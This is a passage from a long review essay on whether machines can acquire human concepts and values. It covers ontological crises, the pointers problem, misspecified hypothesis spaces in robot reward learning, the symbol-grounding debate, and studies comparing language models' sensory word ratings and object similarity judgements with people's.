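If two concepts agree in every possible situation, it makes no practical difference which one a machine uses. A robot that is careful with undetached rabbit parts will be careful with rabbits. The danger comes from concepts that have matched in every case so far but differ in a later one. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that had learned to call a picture "wolf" because of the snow in the background. They also say that a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian because it had no concept of crossing the road away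 from a crosswalk.

Words can narrow the possibilities. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, showed 120 people animations of a human and a robot trying to fetch one of four coloured gems. Half of the participants also saw an instruction such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" A model that combined the exp(β × value) rule with a language model's estimate of how likely each instruction was closely matched people's judgements (correlation 0.96). With the instructions, both the people and the model inferred the goal faster and with less uncertainty. But the model's list of possible goals already included all four gems, and it could match "blue door" to the right door. When people are unsure what each other's words mean, they usually have to ask.

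### Concepts that change

Sotala proposed copying the brain's rules for forming concepts, which might well help a machine learn what people mean by "rabbit". A child who hears the word probably never considers that it could mean undetached rabbit parts, and a machine that formed concepts the same way wouldn't either.

Sotala suggested one version in 2015. A program would first learn to recognise concepts from human brain activity, and engineers would then train the AI so that this program also finds the right concepts in the AI's internal states. In the discussion under Sotala's post, Jacob Cannell pointed out that brains and machines sometimes converge without such training. The first stage of the brain's visual cortex and the first stage of many image-recognition systems end up with much the same filters. That is encouraging, but filters are much simpler than a concept like "still using",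 and experiments are needed to find out whether a measured similarity of this kind helps with human values.

Sotala worried that even a machine that starts with human concepts could later develop *alien concepts*, which add a dimension that people's concepts don't have. For example, in a flat world, a rectangle on the ground might mark a forbidden area. If the machine then discovers height, the original rule doesn't settle whether the rectangle has a roof or goes up forever. The invention of the aeroplane raised a similar question for landowners, and courts and legislators had to decide how far up a person's property goes.

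Peter de Blanc described the same difficulty from the machine's side in 2011 and called it an *ontological crisis*. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that it treats as existing. If its goal is defined in terms of one ontology and it switches to a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. The kitchen robot's goal might be to leave no finished items on the table, where an "item" is any separate blob in the camera image. After an upgrade, it detects surfaces and materials instead, and has to decide whether three stacked plates are one item or three, and whether crumbs count.

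De Blanc considered transferring the goal from the old model to the new one using the translation that makes the two behave as similarly as possible. This seems sensible if the new model only adds detail. But if it adds a distinction the old one never made, such as height, several translations will fit the old model equally well, and the agent's past can't determine which one people would want.

In 2020 John Wentworth described a related difficulty with people's values, which he called the *pointers problem*. People care about things in their own picture of the world, and they can't observe many of those things directly. Suppose a host has a guest with a nut allergy, so she wants the cake she serves to *be* free of nuts, not just to believe that it is. If a robot shows her photographs of two cakes and asks which she prefers, she may rate them equally even though one could kill her guest.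 Her ratings are useful only if the robot is already set up to mention the nuts.

To help a person, a robot has to find something in its own model that corresponds to what the person cares about, and sometimes nothing does. Chemists in the 18th century thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston. If one of them had asked a modern robot to get the phlogiston out of a stuffy room, the robot should probably have opened a window. To work that out, it would have needed to understand the mistaken theory and what the chemist wanted, without believing the theory.

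### Being uncertain about the wrong list

Stuart Russell's proposal, a machine that starts out unsure what people want, seems to avoid the whole problem. Such a machine has a reason to ask questions and to let people stop it, because an objection is evidence about what they want. It doesn't need to start with human values or a complete list of rules.

But its uncertainty covers only the guesses on its list. Step 5 moves probability between these guesses, and a guess that starts at zero stays at zero. The first machine in the corridor example started out uncertain, at 50–50, but after ten days it was almost certain that the woman disliked the room, because its list didn't include the possibility that she didn't know about the door. By then it would have had little reason to ask her.

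Some roboticists have tried to build robots that detect when they are missing a relevant feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot estimates β from the person's behaviour instead of treating it as fixed. If no weighting of the robot's features explains what the person did, the behaviour looks random and the estimate of β is low. If the estimate falls below a set threshold, the robot stops updating the weights and starts learning a new feature.

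In an example from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a person demonstrates how to carry a cup while keeping it away from their body, but the robot has no feature for distance from the body. The warning sign is that the robot's belief spreads out over all its guesses, and the lowest values of β become the most likely.

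This wouldn't help in the corridor, however. If the machine could only count steps, the detour would look like a mistake, its estimate of β would drop, and the alarm would go off. But the machine can also consider the hypothesis that she dislikes the room. Under that hypothesis, the chance of taking the corridor is 1 / (1 + e^(−2β)), which gets closer to 1 as β rises. Its estimate of β therefore goes up, and it infers that she is highly rational and hates the room.

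*Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) uses the term *feature confusion* for cases where a person responds to something the robot can't represent, but the features it does have can still account for the response. This is especially likely when the robot's representation is highly expressive. The only remedy is to collect more human input until no single guess can explain all of it. A bigger model may not solve the problem, because a model that can explain almost anything will rarely detect that its explanation is wrong.

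So Russell's proposal doesn't solve the problem by itself. Engineers could reserve some probability for "something not on the list", which would keep the machine asking. But that option doesn't predict any particular behaviour, so evidence can't confirm or refute it in the usual way, and someone has to choose how quickly its probability should shrink. If it shrinks too fast, the machine stops asking too soon, and if it never shrinks, the machine never stops asking. Such a machine is still better than one that was certain from the start, because people have at least some time to correct it.

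### Teaching a robot what it missed

Several robot studies from 2025 and 2026 have people supply the missing information. They differ in how much is really missing.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a feature that the robot represents but the person neglected during her demonstrations. Someone concentrating on keeping a mug upright may pass a laptop at varying distances, and the robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was just busy with the mug. They give each feature its own β, making the probability of a demonstration proportional to exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ), where φᵢ is the amount of feature i and θᵢ is how much she cares about it. When βᵢ is near zero, θᵢ has almost no effect on the demonstrations. The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, names one it is uncertain about, and asks for more examples.

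Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. On a scale from 0 (worst possible behaviour) to 1 (best), the robot improved by 0.021 on average after it named the feature. It got slightly worse when it gave no guidance (−0.018) or showed people its current route (−0.016). The effects were small, and much of the gain came from how the method weights the new demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Still, people who saw the robot's route often misidentified the problem, while those who heard the feature's name mostly worked on the right one.

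The robot's list included all the relevant features from the start, and the participants had heard all four goals of the task. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which studies how a robot should resolve such neglected features, also assumes that the list of candidate features is given.

A robot can also take irrelevant features into account. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learns to pick up a coffee cup from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to reach for the spot beside the bowl, and then fail when someone takes the bowl away. In the paper's method, people attach markers to the objects that matter and say what they are doing, and the robot uses this information to filter what its camera sees. Robots trained this way did the task better with the same amount of teaching time. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a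 language model does the filtering, using the person's instruction to decide which parts of the scene are irrelevant.

Moving one thing at a time also separates features that normally change together. When a person pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, the push also changes the arm's posture and its distance from everything else on the table. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the robot's motion stays fixed and the person moves the laptop instead, so only the laptop can explain the change. In a test with a cup beside the laptop, none of the models learned from pushes on the arm that the laptop was what mattered. One learned it after the laptop had moved. This is about as close as a robot can get to solving the practical side of Quine's problem, but Ngui and colleagues made all the examples themselves and labelled properties such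 as "open" and "fragile" by hand.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, the method that comes closest to giving a robot a concept it lacks. A person types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model, GPT-4o, then edits the robot's features in three steps. It adds distance to the laptop, generalises this to all electronics, and masks features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance to a bowl. In simulated navigation tasks that needed all three edits, FLEX scored 0.99 out of 1. A method that could only add features scored 0.69, one that could only remove them scored 0.83, and a language model that rewrote the whole feature list at once scored 0.78.

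Twelve people then typed corrections while watching a simulated robot arm, and rated FLEX significantly higher than both the add-only and the remove-only method for understanding what they meant. But the researchers had chosen the preference that each person was correcting the robot towards, and the screen showed the ideal path. In an ordinary kitchen, the person first has to notice that something is wrong and work out what it is.

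The new concepts in FLEX come from the language model, which learned from human writing that laptops and phones belong together and that neither should get wet. That makes Russell's difficulty less serious for concepts most people share, because a robot can get the ones it lacks from the language model. It doesn't help much with unusual concepts, and the paper acknowledges that FLEX breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. In the paper's coffee task, the robot should learn to ignore a wooden bowl because it is irrelevant. If the bowl had belonged to the owner's grandmother, the language model would have had no information showing that it mattered more than the laptop.

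## Does a model need senses to understand human concepts?

The language model in FLEX had never touched water, but it could supply the idea that phones shouldn't get wet. Some philosophers and linguists think such a model can't mean anything by "wet", even if it uses the word sensibly. Psychologists have measured how closely models' judgements about wet, red and heavy things match people's.

### A dictionary and an octopus

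Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese with only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. When she looks up the word for "horse", she finds a definition made of other Chinese words, which she also has to look up. Harnad calls this a merry-go-round because each definition leads only to other definitions, and she never learns what any of the words mean.

Harnad still saw a use for definitions. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes will understand "zebra" when told it means a horse with stripes, and could then pick one out at the zoo. So some words need a direct connection to the world, and the rest can be defined in terms of them. Harnad thought the senses supply that connection through two kinds of internal state. *Iconic* representations preserve the shape that an object projects onto the sense organs. *Categorical* representations keep only the features that reliably separate,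 say, horses from cows.

*Language writ large* applies this argument to ChatGPT. It claims that language models completely lack the human capacity to connect words to things, and that some of their apparent depth may come from constraints built into human language, which show up at a large enough scale.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two castaways on separate islands send each other messages in English through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so it seems to mean nothing by "coconut", even if the castaways are happy with its replies.

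Bender and Koller also expected the castaways to realize they were talking to an impostor. They thought the octopus would have no useful answer if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never perceived the objects involved. This prediction now looks wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, and in their version of the story the castaways may never notice the switch. The remaining claim is that the octopus's words are meaningless even when its answers are perfect, which no number of good answers can refute.

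### How a word might refer without senses

Coelho Mollo and Millière respond with a theory of what makes an internal state *about* something. They first question whether senses would solve Harnad's problem. Inside a network, connecting the word "mug" to a picture of a mug means connecting one list of numbers to another, which doesn't explain why either list is about mugs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything a person perceives and does from birth. Scientists fit millions of people with it and train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would link words to sights, sounds and movements in great detail. Yet like a language model, it would have learned only from records of other people's contact with the world. The recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière consider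 this a difference of degree.

On their account, a state refers to a thing if it carries information about the thing, the system uses that information, and learning or evolution gave the state the function of tracking the thing. Without that history, the state would have no function and so couldn't be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke from a fog machine isn't an error, because smoke doesn't have the function of indicating fire. A brain cell that evolved to detect edges is in error when it fires where there is no edge.

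A network that only predicts text seems to have the function of tracking text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback can give it further connections to the world. For example, if people mark down the answer that penguins can fly, and do so because of what penguins are like, training favours internal states that track penguins as well as the word "penguin". According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they also accept that some models can refer to things in limited domains without this training.

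Harnad could object that only the human raters observe the world. This seems too strict, because most people can refer to Neptune only because astronomers have observed it for them. A more serious problem is that raters can't check everything. If they reward whatever sounds true, the model's states may track what people believe about penguins rather than the facts about them. That might not be a bad result for an agent whose job is to understand people.

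These arguments lead to different predictions about connecting a text-trained model to the world. If text contains only links between words, as the dictionary story suggests, the model should have to learn from scratch what each basic word refers to. If text also preserves some of the world's structure, as Coelho Mollo and Millière think, a few examples should connect many words to their referents at once. They also wouldn't expect a camera alone to guarantee that the model's words refer to things in the world.

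*Symbols and grounding in large language models* describes a more general test, comparing the concepts of systems with and without grounding. If nobody can measure a difference, there is little reason to think grounding matters to the question at hand.

### Colours from text

In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how language models arrange colour words with a chart that places colours further apart the more different they look to people. The two arrangements had a similar structure. Raja Marjieh and colleagues later asked GPT models to judge the similarity of pairs of colours, sounds and tastes from written descriptions. The models' answers correlated with people's in all six types of sensation tested, and their colour judgements reproduced the colour wheel. GPT-4, which was also trained on images, had no particular advantage on colour.

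The right structure isn't enough for reference, though. A street plan with no labels can have every distance correct and still be useless to a visitor who doesn't know which street she is on, unless she can match a landmark or two to the plan.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe experiments by Patel and Pavlick (2022) on GPT-3, which had learned only from text. Patel and Pavlick showed it a few colour words with the codes that computer screens use, such as 255, 0, 0 for red, and asked for the codes of other colours. It did well. They also made small grid worlds out of text characters and gave it examples of which positions count as "left" or "north". GPT-3, unlike smaller models, could then handle new grids and related directions that weren't in the examples, even after the researchers had rotated the worlds.

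Web pages contain many colour codes, so GPT-3 may have memorised some of the answers. Memorisation is a much less likely explanation for the results on the rotated grids. A large language model seems able to learn the structure of a domain from text and to need only a few examples to connect that structure to something outside text.

So a model probably doesn't need senses of its own for its words to refer to things in general. It needs some connection to the world, and the people who write and rate its text may be able to provide it. But the kitchen robot still needs a camera or a person's description to apply the word "mug" to the mug in front of it.

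### Eighteen ratings for each word

Most people know much more about an orange than that its color lies between red and yellow. Xu, Peng and colleagues tested a far wider range of knowledge in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025). They took ratings that thousands of people had given to English words and asked four models for the same ratings: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini. As far as outsiders know, GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, and the other two from images as well.

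Seven of the ratings covered qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement: how pleasant, exciting, large, concrete and easy to imagine something is, how much control the word makes people feel, and how strongly they associate it with men or women. Six measured how much people experience it through touch, hearing, smell, taste, sight or sensations inside the body, such as hunger, and the last five did the same for movements of the legs, arms, mouth, torso or head. The models kept answering that they had no body, so Xu and colleagues asked how much *human beings* experience each thing.

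GPT-4's ratings of words correlated with people's at 0.93 for both pleasantness and concreteness, but at 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm movements. Even GPT-3.5 reached 0.90 for pleasantness. All four models did significantly worse on senses and movements than on the other seven ratings, and this was still true after Xu and colleagues controlled for how concrete the words were.

People disagree with each other too, so Xu and colleagues also checked whether a model resembled an individual person as closely as another person did. The table counts the ratings for which they found no credible evidence that the model did worse.

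| Model | Other qualities (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movements (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, text only | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4, text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM, text only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini, text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4's results are less impressive than they look, because matching how well two people's ratings correlate is a fairly low bar. Suppose each person's ratings consist of a shared consensus plus some personal quirks. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.5, a model that reproduced the consensus perfectly would correlate with each person at √0.5, or about 0.71. A model that reached only 0.5 would pass the test but miss much of what people agree on.

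How similar two words are depends on all their ratings together. Pasta and roses may both smell strong, but pasta is more like noodles overall. When Xu and colleagues compared whole patterns of similarity between words, the GPT models matched people almost as well on the senses as on the other seven qualities, but far less well on movements. The Google models did much worse on both senses and movements.

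### Did the pictures help?

If learning from images helped GPT-4, it should have improved on GPT-3.5 mostly in ratings related to sight. Xu and colleagues used people's ratings to measure how closely each type of rating is related to sight. Words that are easy to imagine tend to get high ratings for sight (a correlation of 0.69), while ratings for taste and sight are nearly unrelated (0.01). These correlations explained about 70% of the variation across rating types in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and about 26% in how much Gemini improved on PaLM.

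This is consistent with pictures helping, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too. A new generation of model usually differs in size, in the amount and quality of its training text, and in how its makers trained it afterwards. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of images because the companies disclose so little.

Some of their numbers also fit poorly with an explanation based on images. On taste, GPT-3.5 resembled individual people less than they resembled each other, by 2.79 standard deviations. For GPT-4, the gap was only 0.05. Training on images seems unlikely to explain such a large improvement on taste, which has so little to do with sight. Gemini, which learned from images, was 1.79 standard deviations short on sight, compared with 2.10 for PaLM. DeepSeek-V3, a later model that learned from text only, did about as well as GPT-4.

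The ratings from the GPT models date from May and June 2023, and current models may well do better. Their makers have changed so many things since then that a better score wouldn't show which change caused it.

### Teaching a model to rate like a person

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tried to bring a model's sensory ratings of words closer to people's without adding any senses. GPT-4o mini, the small model they started with, can process images, but its ratings for sight had a slightly negative correlation with people's (−0.08). They then trained it on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others.

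The match between the model's overall pattern of ratings and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 on English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the match between the model's ratings and people's on movements also improved, from 0.105 to 0.345.

A model can produce fairly human-like sensory ratings without a body. The people who supplied the ratings had bodies, though, and training on their ratings gave the model some of what they had learned through their senses. It is therefore hard to treat the original failure as proof that language can't convey sensory knowledge. Ordinary text may simply not contain enough of that knowledge in a usable form, because few people write down details such as how much they use their torso to experience a flower.

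But rating flowers is a narrow skill. Wu and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on 800 multiple-choice questions about perception, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, and its ratings hardly improved. One might expect a person who learned more about roughness to get better at both tasks, so the model may have learned a task more than a concept. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the model trained on English ratings got 25,938 examples.

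*The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two psychology experiments, in which people list properties of a concept, with 21 language models. For abstract words, people often mention sensations, feelings and social situations, and the models' answers differed greatly and consistently from theirs. Yet the paper also found internal features related to such experiences in Google's Gemma models. A model can apparently represent something about bodily experience without using it as people do when describing a concept.

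It is also slightly odd to rate words on their own, because an ambiguous word can refer to things that people experience differently. People might experience a bat mainly by sight if it is an animal and mainly with their hands if it is sports equipment. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* therefore provides human ratings for ambiguous words in context. An agent that works with people will also mostly encounter words in context.

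### Pictures without the extra size

The best way to find out what pictures add would be to train two models of the same size on the same text and give only one of them pictures. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to this than Xu and colleagues could, by comparing vision-language models with the text-only models they were built from.

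One test has 1,400 written questions about perception, such as whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. In four matched pairs of models, the vision-language model always scored higher than the text-only one, but only by 2.3 percentage points on average. Size made a much bigger difference. The version of the text-only model Qwen2 with 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) beat the 7-billion version by 14.5 points. Researchers who compared a small text-only model with a large vision-language model could easily credit training on pictures with an improvement that came mostly from size.

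Even matched pairs aren't a perfect test. Developers usually train vision-language models on more text as well as pictures, and the extra text could account for part of the small gain. The additional training might also damage some of the model's earlier knowledge, which would hide a benefit from the pictures.

Another test checked whether a model represents a word such as "small" as more similar to "little" than to "big". Vision-language models generally did no better than related text-only models. BERT, a text-only model from 2018, had the highest overall score, 72%. Some mistakes had more to do with spelling than with the senses, as when models put "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened".

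Oddly, the models did worst on questions about sight, the one sense that some of them had training in. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 60% of these right, compared with 85% for people. On hearing, touch, taste and smell it scored 92%, slightly above people's 88%, although it has never tasted or smelled anything. (It had also helped to generate candidate questions, and the human scores come from only seven students, so the exact ranking isn't worth much.)

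Differences between the questions explain a lot of this. Many of the visual questions require imagining a change, such as cutting a 3 in two and working out which way the lower half opens. The questions about other senses mostly involve comparing familiar things. So the models seem to have had more trouble with spatial reasoning than with facts about how things look. Training GPT-4o mini on questions of this kind raised its overall score from 58% to 79%, but it still averaged 67% on the three most spatial tasks, where people averaged 91%.

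### One child's view

Pictures appear to be more useful when there is little text. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a small network on 61 hours of recordings from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match what the camera saw with what people were saying. Given a word such as "ball", it then picked the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers trained it on shuffled recordings, in which the words no longer matched the scenes, it did about as well as guessing.

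This is good evidence that fairly modest experience is enough to start connecting words to things. The network couldn't move, touch anything or ask a question, and it had no mechanism designed specifically for learning language. But the test covered only 22 everyday concepts, and recognising a ball in a picture is a small part of having the concept. The result also doesn't show that sight is necessary, because a network that learns from text alone can't take a picture test.

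In a more direct comparison in 2023, Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues trained language models with and without images on different amounts of text and tested how well they had learned word meanings. Images helped, but almost only when there was little text. When the models could also learn from rich patterns in the text, the advantage sometimes disappeared.

According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-3 learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years, which helps explain this. A child learns from far less language. Sight may therefore help a child learn words much faster but add little to what a huge model eventually learns, at least when the test is also in words. The small gains that Yang and colleagues found in much larger models are consistent with this.

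### People who have never seen colour

People born blind can show how much a person can learn about a sense without having it. Yang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Judy Kim and colleagues in which blind participants found it much harder than sighted ones to group animals by colour. Colour is unusually hard to learn indirectly, but blind people can learn a good deal about an animal's shape, texture and size from descriptions, and infer some of it from the kind of animal it is.

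But not knowing the colour of a particular animal is different from not understanding colour. In 2021 Kim and colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars were, and they gave similar explanations. Conversation seems to convey why things have the colours they do better than it conveys which colours those are, perhaps because sighted people rarely mention that bananas are yellow.

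Blind people's knowledge of colour shows that two people can share most of a concept, and talk about it without much trouble, when only one of them has the relevant experience. But blind people can still touch, hear, taste and move around. They know what it is to perceive something and can use one sense to make up for another, so their knowledge of colour doesn't show that language would be enough for a text-only model, which has no senses.

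Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study by Xu and colleagues, describe a view in which people can acquire knowledge through their senses and movements, but also from language alone. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether concepts come from the senses or from words, because both contribute.

There is much stronger evidence that senses help a model learn sensory detail than that they are necessary for it. How much they help depends on what other sources the model can learn from and how much detail it needs. A kitchen robot should know that coffee is often hot and leaves stains, and it can learn both facts from text. It could do its job without knowing what coffee tastes like.

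### Adding a body

Movement was the weakest area for the GPT models that Xu and colleagues tested. They suggest that people may write less about how they move than about what they perceive, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. They point out that damage to brain areas that control movement can make it harder for people to process action words. The experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that missing information in text is at least part of the explanation, because ratings alone improved the model's match with people on movement.

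If bodily experience is important for understanding, training a model on robot data should improve more than its ability to control robots. Early evidence comes from PaLM-E, a model that Google researchers described in 2023 and trained on robot tasks together with general images and text. This mixture made it better at robot tasks than training on robot data alone, but there was little sign that the robot data improved its other abilities. The smallest version's scores on language-generation tests fell by about 87%, and the largest version's fell by about 4%.

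Later robot models have followed a similar approach. Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics (2025) by giving its general Gemini 2.0 model further training on physical scenes and robot movements, and reported gains mainly in spatial reasoning and robot control. The same year, the company Physical Intelligence reported that adding a new movement component to a vision-language model can damage what the model already knows. To address this, it stopped the new component's training signal from altering the rest of the network.

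These developers wanted better robots, and their experiments don't settle whether acting in the world improves general understanding. A fair test would train one copy of a model on robot data and another on an equal amount of other new data, then compare them on questions unrelated to robots. The evidence that understanding language helps robots is currently much stronger than the evidence that training on robot data improves a model's understanding of language.

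Physical skill requires more than knowledge of words. A language model may give excellent instructions for carrying a full mug, and may even rate "carry" exactly as people do, but neither ability is enough for a robot to carry the mug without spilling the coffee. The robot has to sense how the coffee is moving and adjust its grip and speed in response. It also needs some way of learning how its movements affect the coffee, whether from practice, from recordings of other robots or from engineers who work out the controls in advance.

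The practice doesn't have to involve a physical body, though. In 2018 OpenAI trained a controller for a robot hand entirely in simulation, with many variations in properties such as friction and weight. The controller could then turn a block in the fingers of a real hand, as long as it had cameras or other sensors to track the block.

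## Does a closer match with human concepts help a model learn human values?

A model can pick up human-like concepts from text, pictures or robot data. Without knowing which source the concepts came from, researchers can measure *representational alignment*, the similarity between how a model and how people arrange the same set of items. If concepts have to come before values, as Rane and colleagues argue, a model with closer alignment should learn human values more easily.

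### Measuring the match

One common method is the odd-one-out task. A person looks at three objects and picks the one least like the other two, leaving the most similar pair. Unlike a rating scale, the task doesn't require people to agree on what a 7 out of 10 means, according to *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022). People still disagree about the odd one out, so on one large set of photographs, the best possible model would match individual choices only about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

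*Representational similarity analysis* compares two tables of distances. One lists how far apart people place each pair of items, and the other lists how far apart the model's vectors for those items are. Comparing distances avoids having to match the vectors directly to a person's thoughts, which nobody can do. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly the two tables order the pairs, from 1 if the orders are identical to −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

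Suppose researchers ask people how similarly dangerous a knife, a spoon and a pair of scissors are. They also test a model that sorts objects by whether they belong in a table setting.

| Pair | People's rank, by danger | Model's rank, by table setting | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife and scissors | 1 (closest) | 3 | −2 |
| Spoon and scissors | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Knife and spoon | 3 (furthest) | 1 | 2 |

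With n = 3 pairs, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8) / (3 × 8) = −1. In an odd-one-out task, the people would pick the spoon and the model the scissors.

The model could hardly do worse on this question. But if the researchers had asked which objects go together at dinner, the same people might have ranked the pairs exactly as the model did, giving a correlation of 1, even though their concepts would not have changed. Most studies just ask which objects are similar and let people decide in what respect, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the model matches people in the respect that matters for safety.

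Three pairs are also far too few for a real test. They have only six possible orders, so a model that ranked them at random would get a perfect score one time in six.

### Everyday objects

The largest comparisons use THINGS, a collection of 1,854 common objects. These objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, and people have judged 4.7 million of them. For *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected the same number of judgements from each of two models that are now several generations old. ChatGPT-3.5 received descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures.

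Du and colleagues then searched for a short list of dimensions, such as "animal-related", that would predict the choices. About 66 were enough for each model and for people. Objects that people put in the same category also had similar scores on these dimensions. A simple program that used only the dimensions sorted objects into 18 categories with 83% accuracy using ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions, 78% using Gemini's and 87% using people's. Guessing would have given about 10%.

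All three shared many dimensions, including food, animals and transport. But only people had dimensions for red, white and tubular things, while the models had narrower categories of their own, such as headwear and livestock. This fits the weaker match on sensory ratings that Xu and colleagues found. The difference could matter in a kitchen where a red ring on the hob means it's hot.

The score also depends on how researchers probe the model. Du and colleagues compared models with people on a set of 48 objects. Similarities derived from the choices of the vision-language model Qwen2-VL correlated with people's at 0.70, but those derived from distances between its internal representations correlated at only 0.42. For the text-only model Llama 3.1, the two correlations were 0.51 and 0.49. A model can apparently give human-like answers without having equally human-like internal representations,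 though this distance measure may miss some of the similarity.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, went further and changed the arrangement. They first adjusted a large vision model, the teacher, to imitate people's choices on THINGS. They then used the teacher to judge a huge number of new photo triplets and trained smaller models to reproduce its judgements, so that a modest amount of human data could train many models.

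To test the results, they asked 473 people to pick the odd one out in three kinds of triplet: three objects from very different categories, three from the same category, and two from one category with a third from another. The table gives the range across models.

| Kind of triplet | Match before | Match after | Match between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
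| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Across a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The retrained models beat people in the first row because the test compares each answer with the majority's, and individual people have their quirks.

Before retraining, one model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because they had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards it placed them near other animals. The models also became unsure about the same triplets as people. For triplets from very different categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

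Retraining also helped with ordinary image recognition. When models had to learn each category from a single example, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests. Retrained models also performed better when test images came from different subgroups than the training images, and scored up to 9.5 percentage points higher on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation across models, because the same models improved after a deliberate change. But the smaller models learned from a large, capable teacher model as well as from people's choices, and we can't tell from the before-and-after scores alone how much each contributed. The tests also didn't measure whether the models knew what people want. Better recognition can make a robot safer, for example by helping it identify a bread knife in poor light, but the robot may still not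 know that it shouldn't hand the knife to a toddler.

### Would models get there anyway?

Sotala suggested in 2015 that capable models might develop human-like concepts on their own. If they do, retraining might be unnecessary. Two later hypotheses make similar predictions, and neither requires the model to have a human-like body.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis* in 2024. It holds that models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world as they become more capable, even if their designs or kinds of training data differ. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes images, text and brain activity as projections of one underlying reality. For example, a photograph of a mug and a caption describing it are very different kinds of data about the same object.

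John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, from about 2021, is that much of the world can be summarized usefully with most of the detail left out, and that many kinds of mind will discover the same summaries. For example, a room full of air has an enormous number of molecules, but someone outside it can predict almost everything they care about from the temperature and a few other quantities. If he is right, a machine would find concepts such as "temperature" and "tree" useful whether or not it resembled us.

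Huh and colleagues' evidence was that more capable models had more similar arrangements. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons to distrust the similarity scores behind this finding. Wider models, whose vectors contain more numbers, can look more similar by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the best score. Two 10-layer models give 100 pairs to compare, and two 40-layer models give 1,600, so deeper models can get a higher best score by chance.

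Gröger and colleagues estimated how much similarity between models would arise by chance and corrected for it. The trend towards a shared overall arrangement mostly disappeared, but models still became increasingly similar in which items they placed closest together. For instance, two models might both place a knife near a fork and scissors, but differ in how far they place cutlery from dogs.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the global trend because of how it handles the best score across layers. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

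Muttenthaler and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared vision models with people. Before retraining, the models captured similarities between dog breeds better than the relationship between dogs and fish. Perhaps models can easily learn relationships between similar things from almost any data but need more guidance to learn broader ones.

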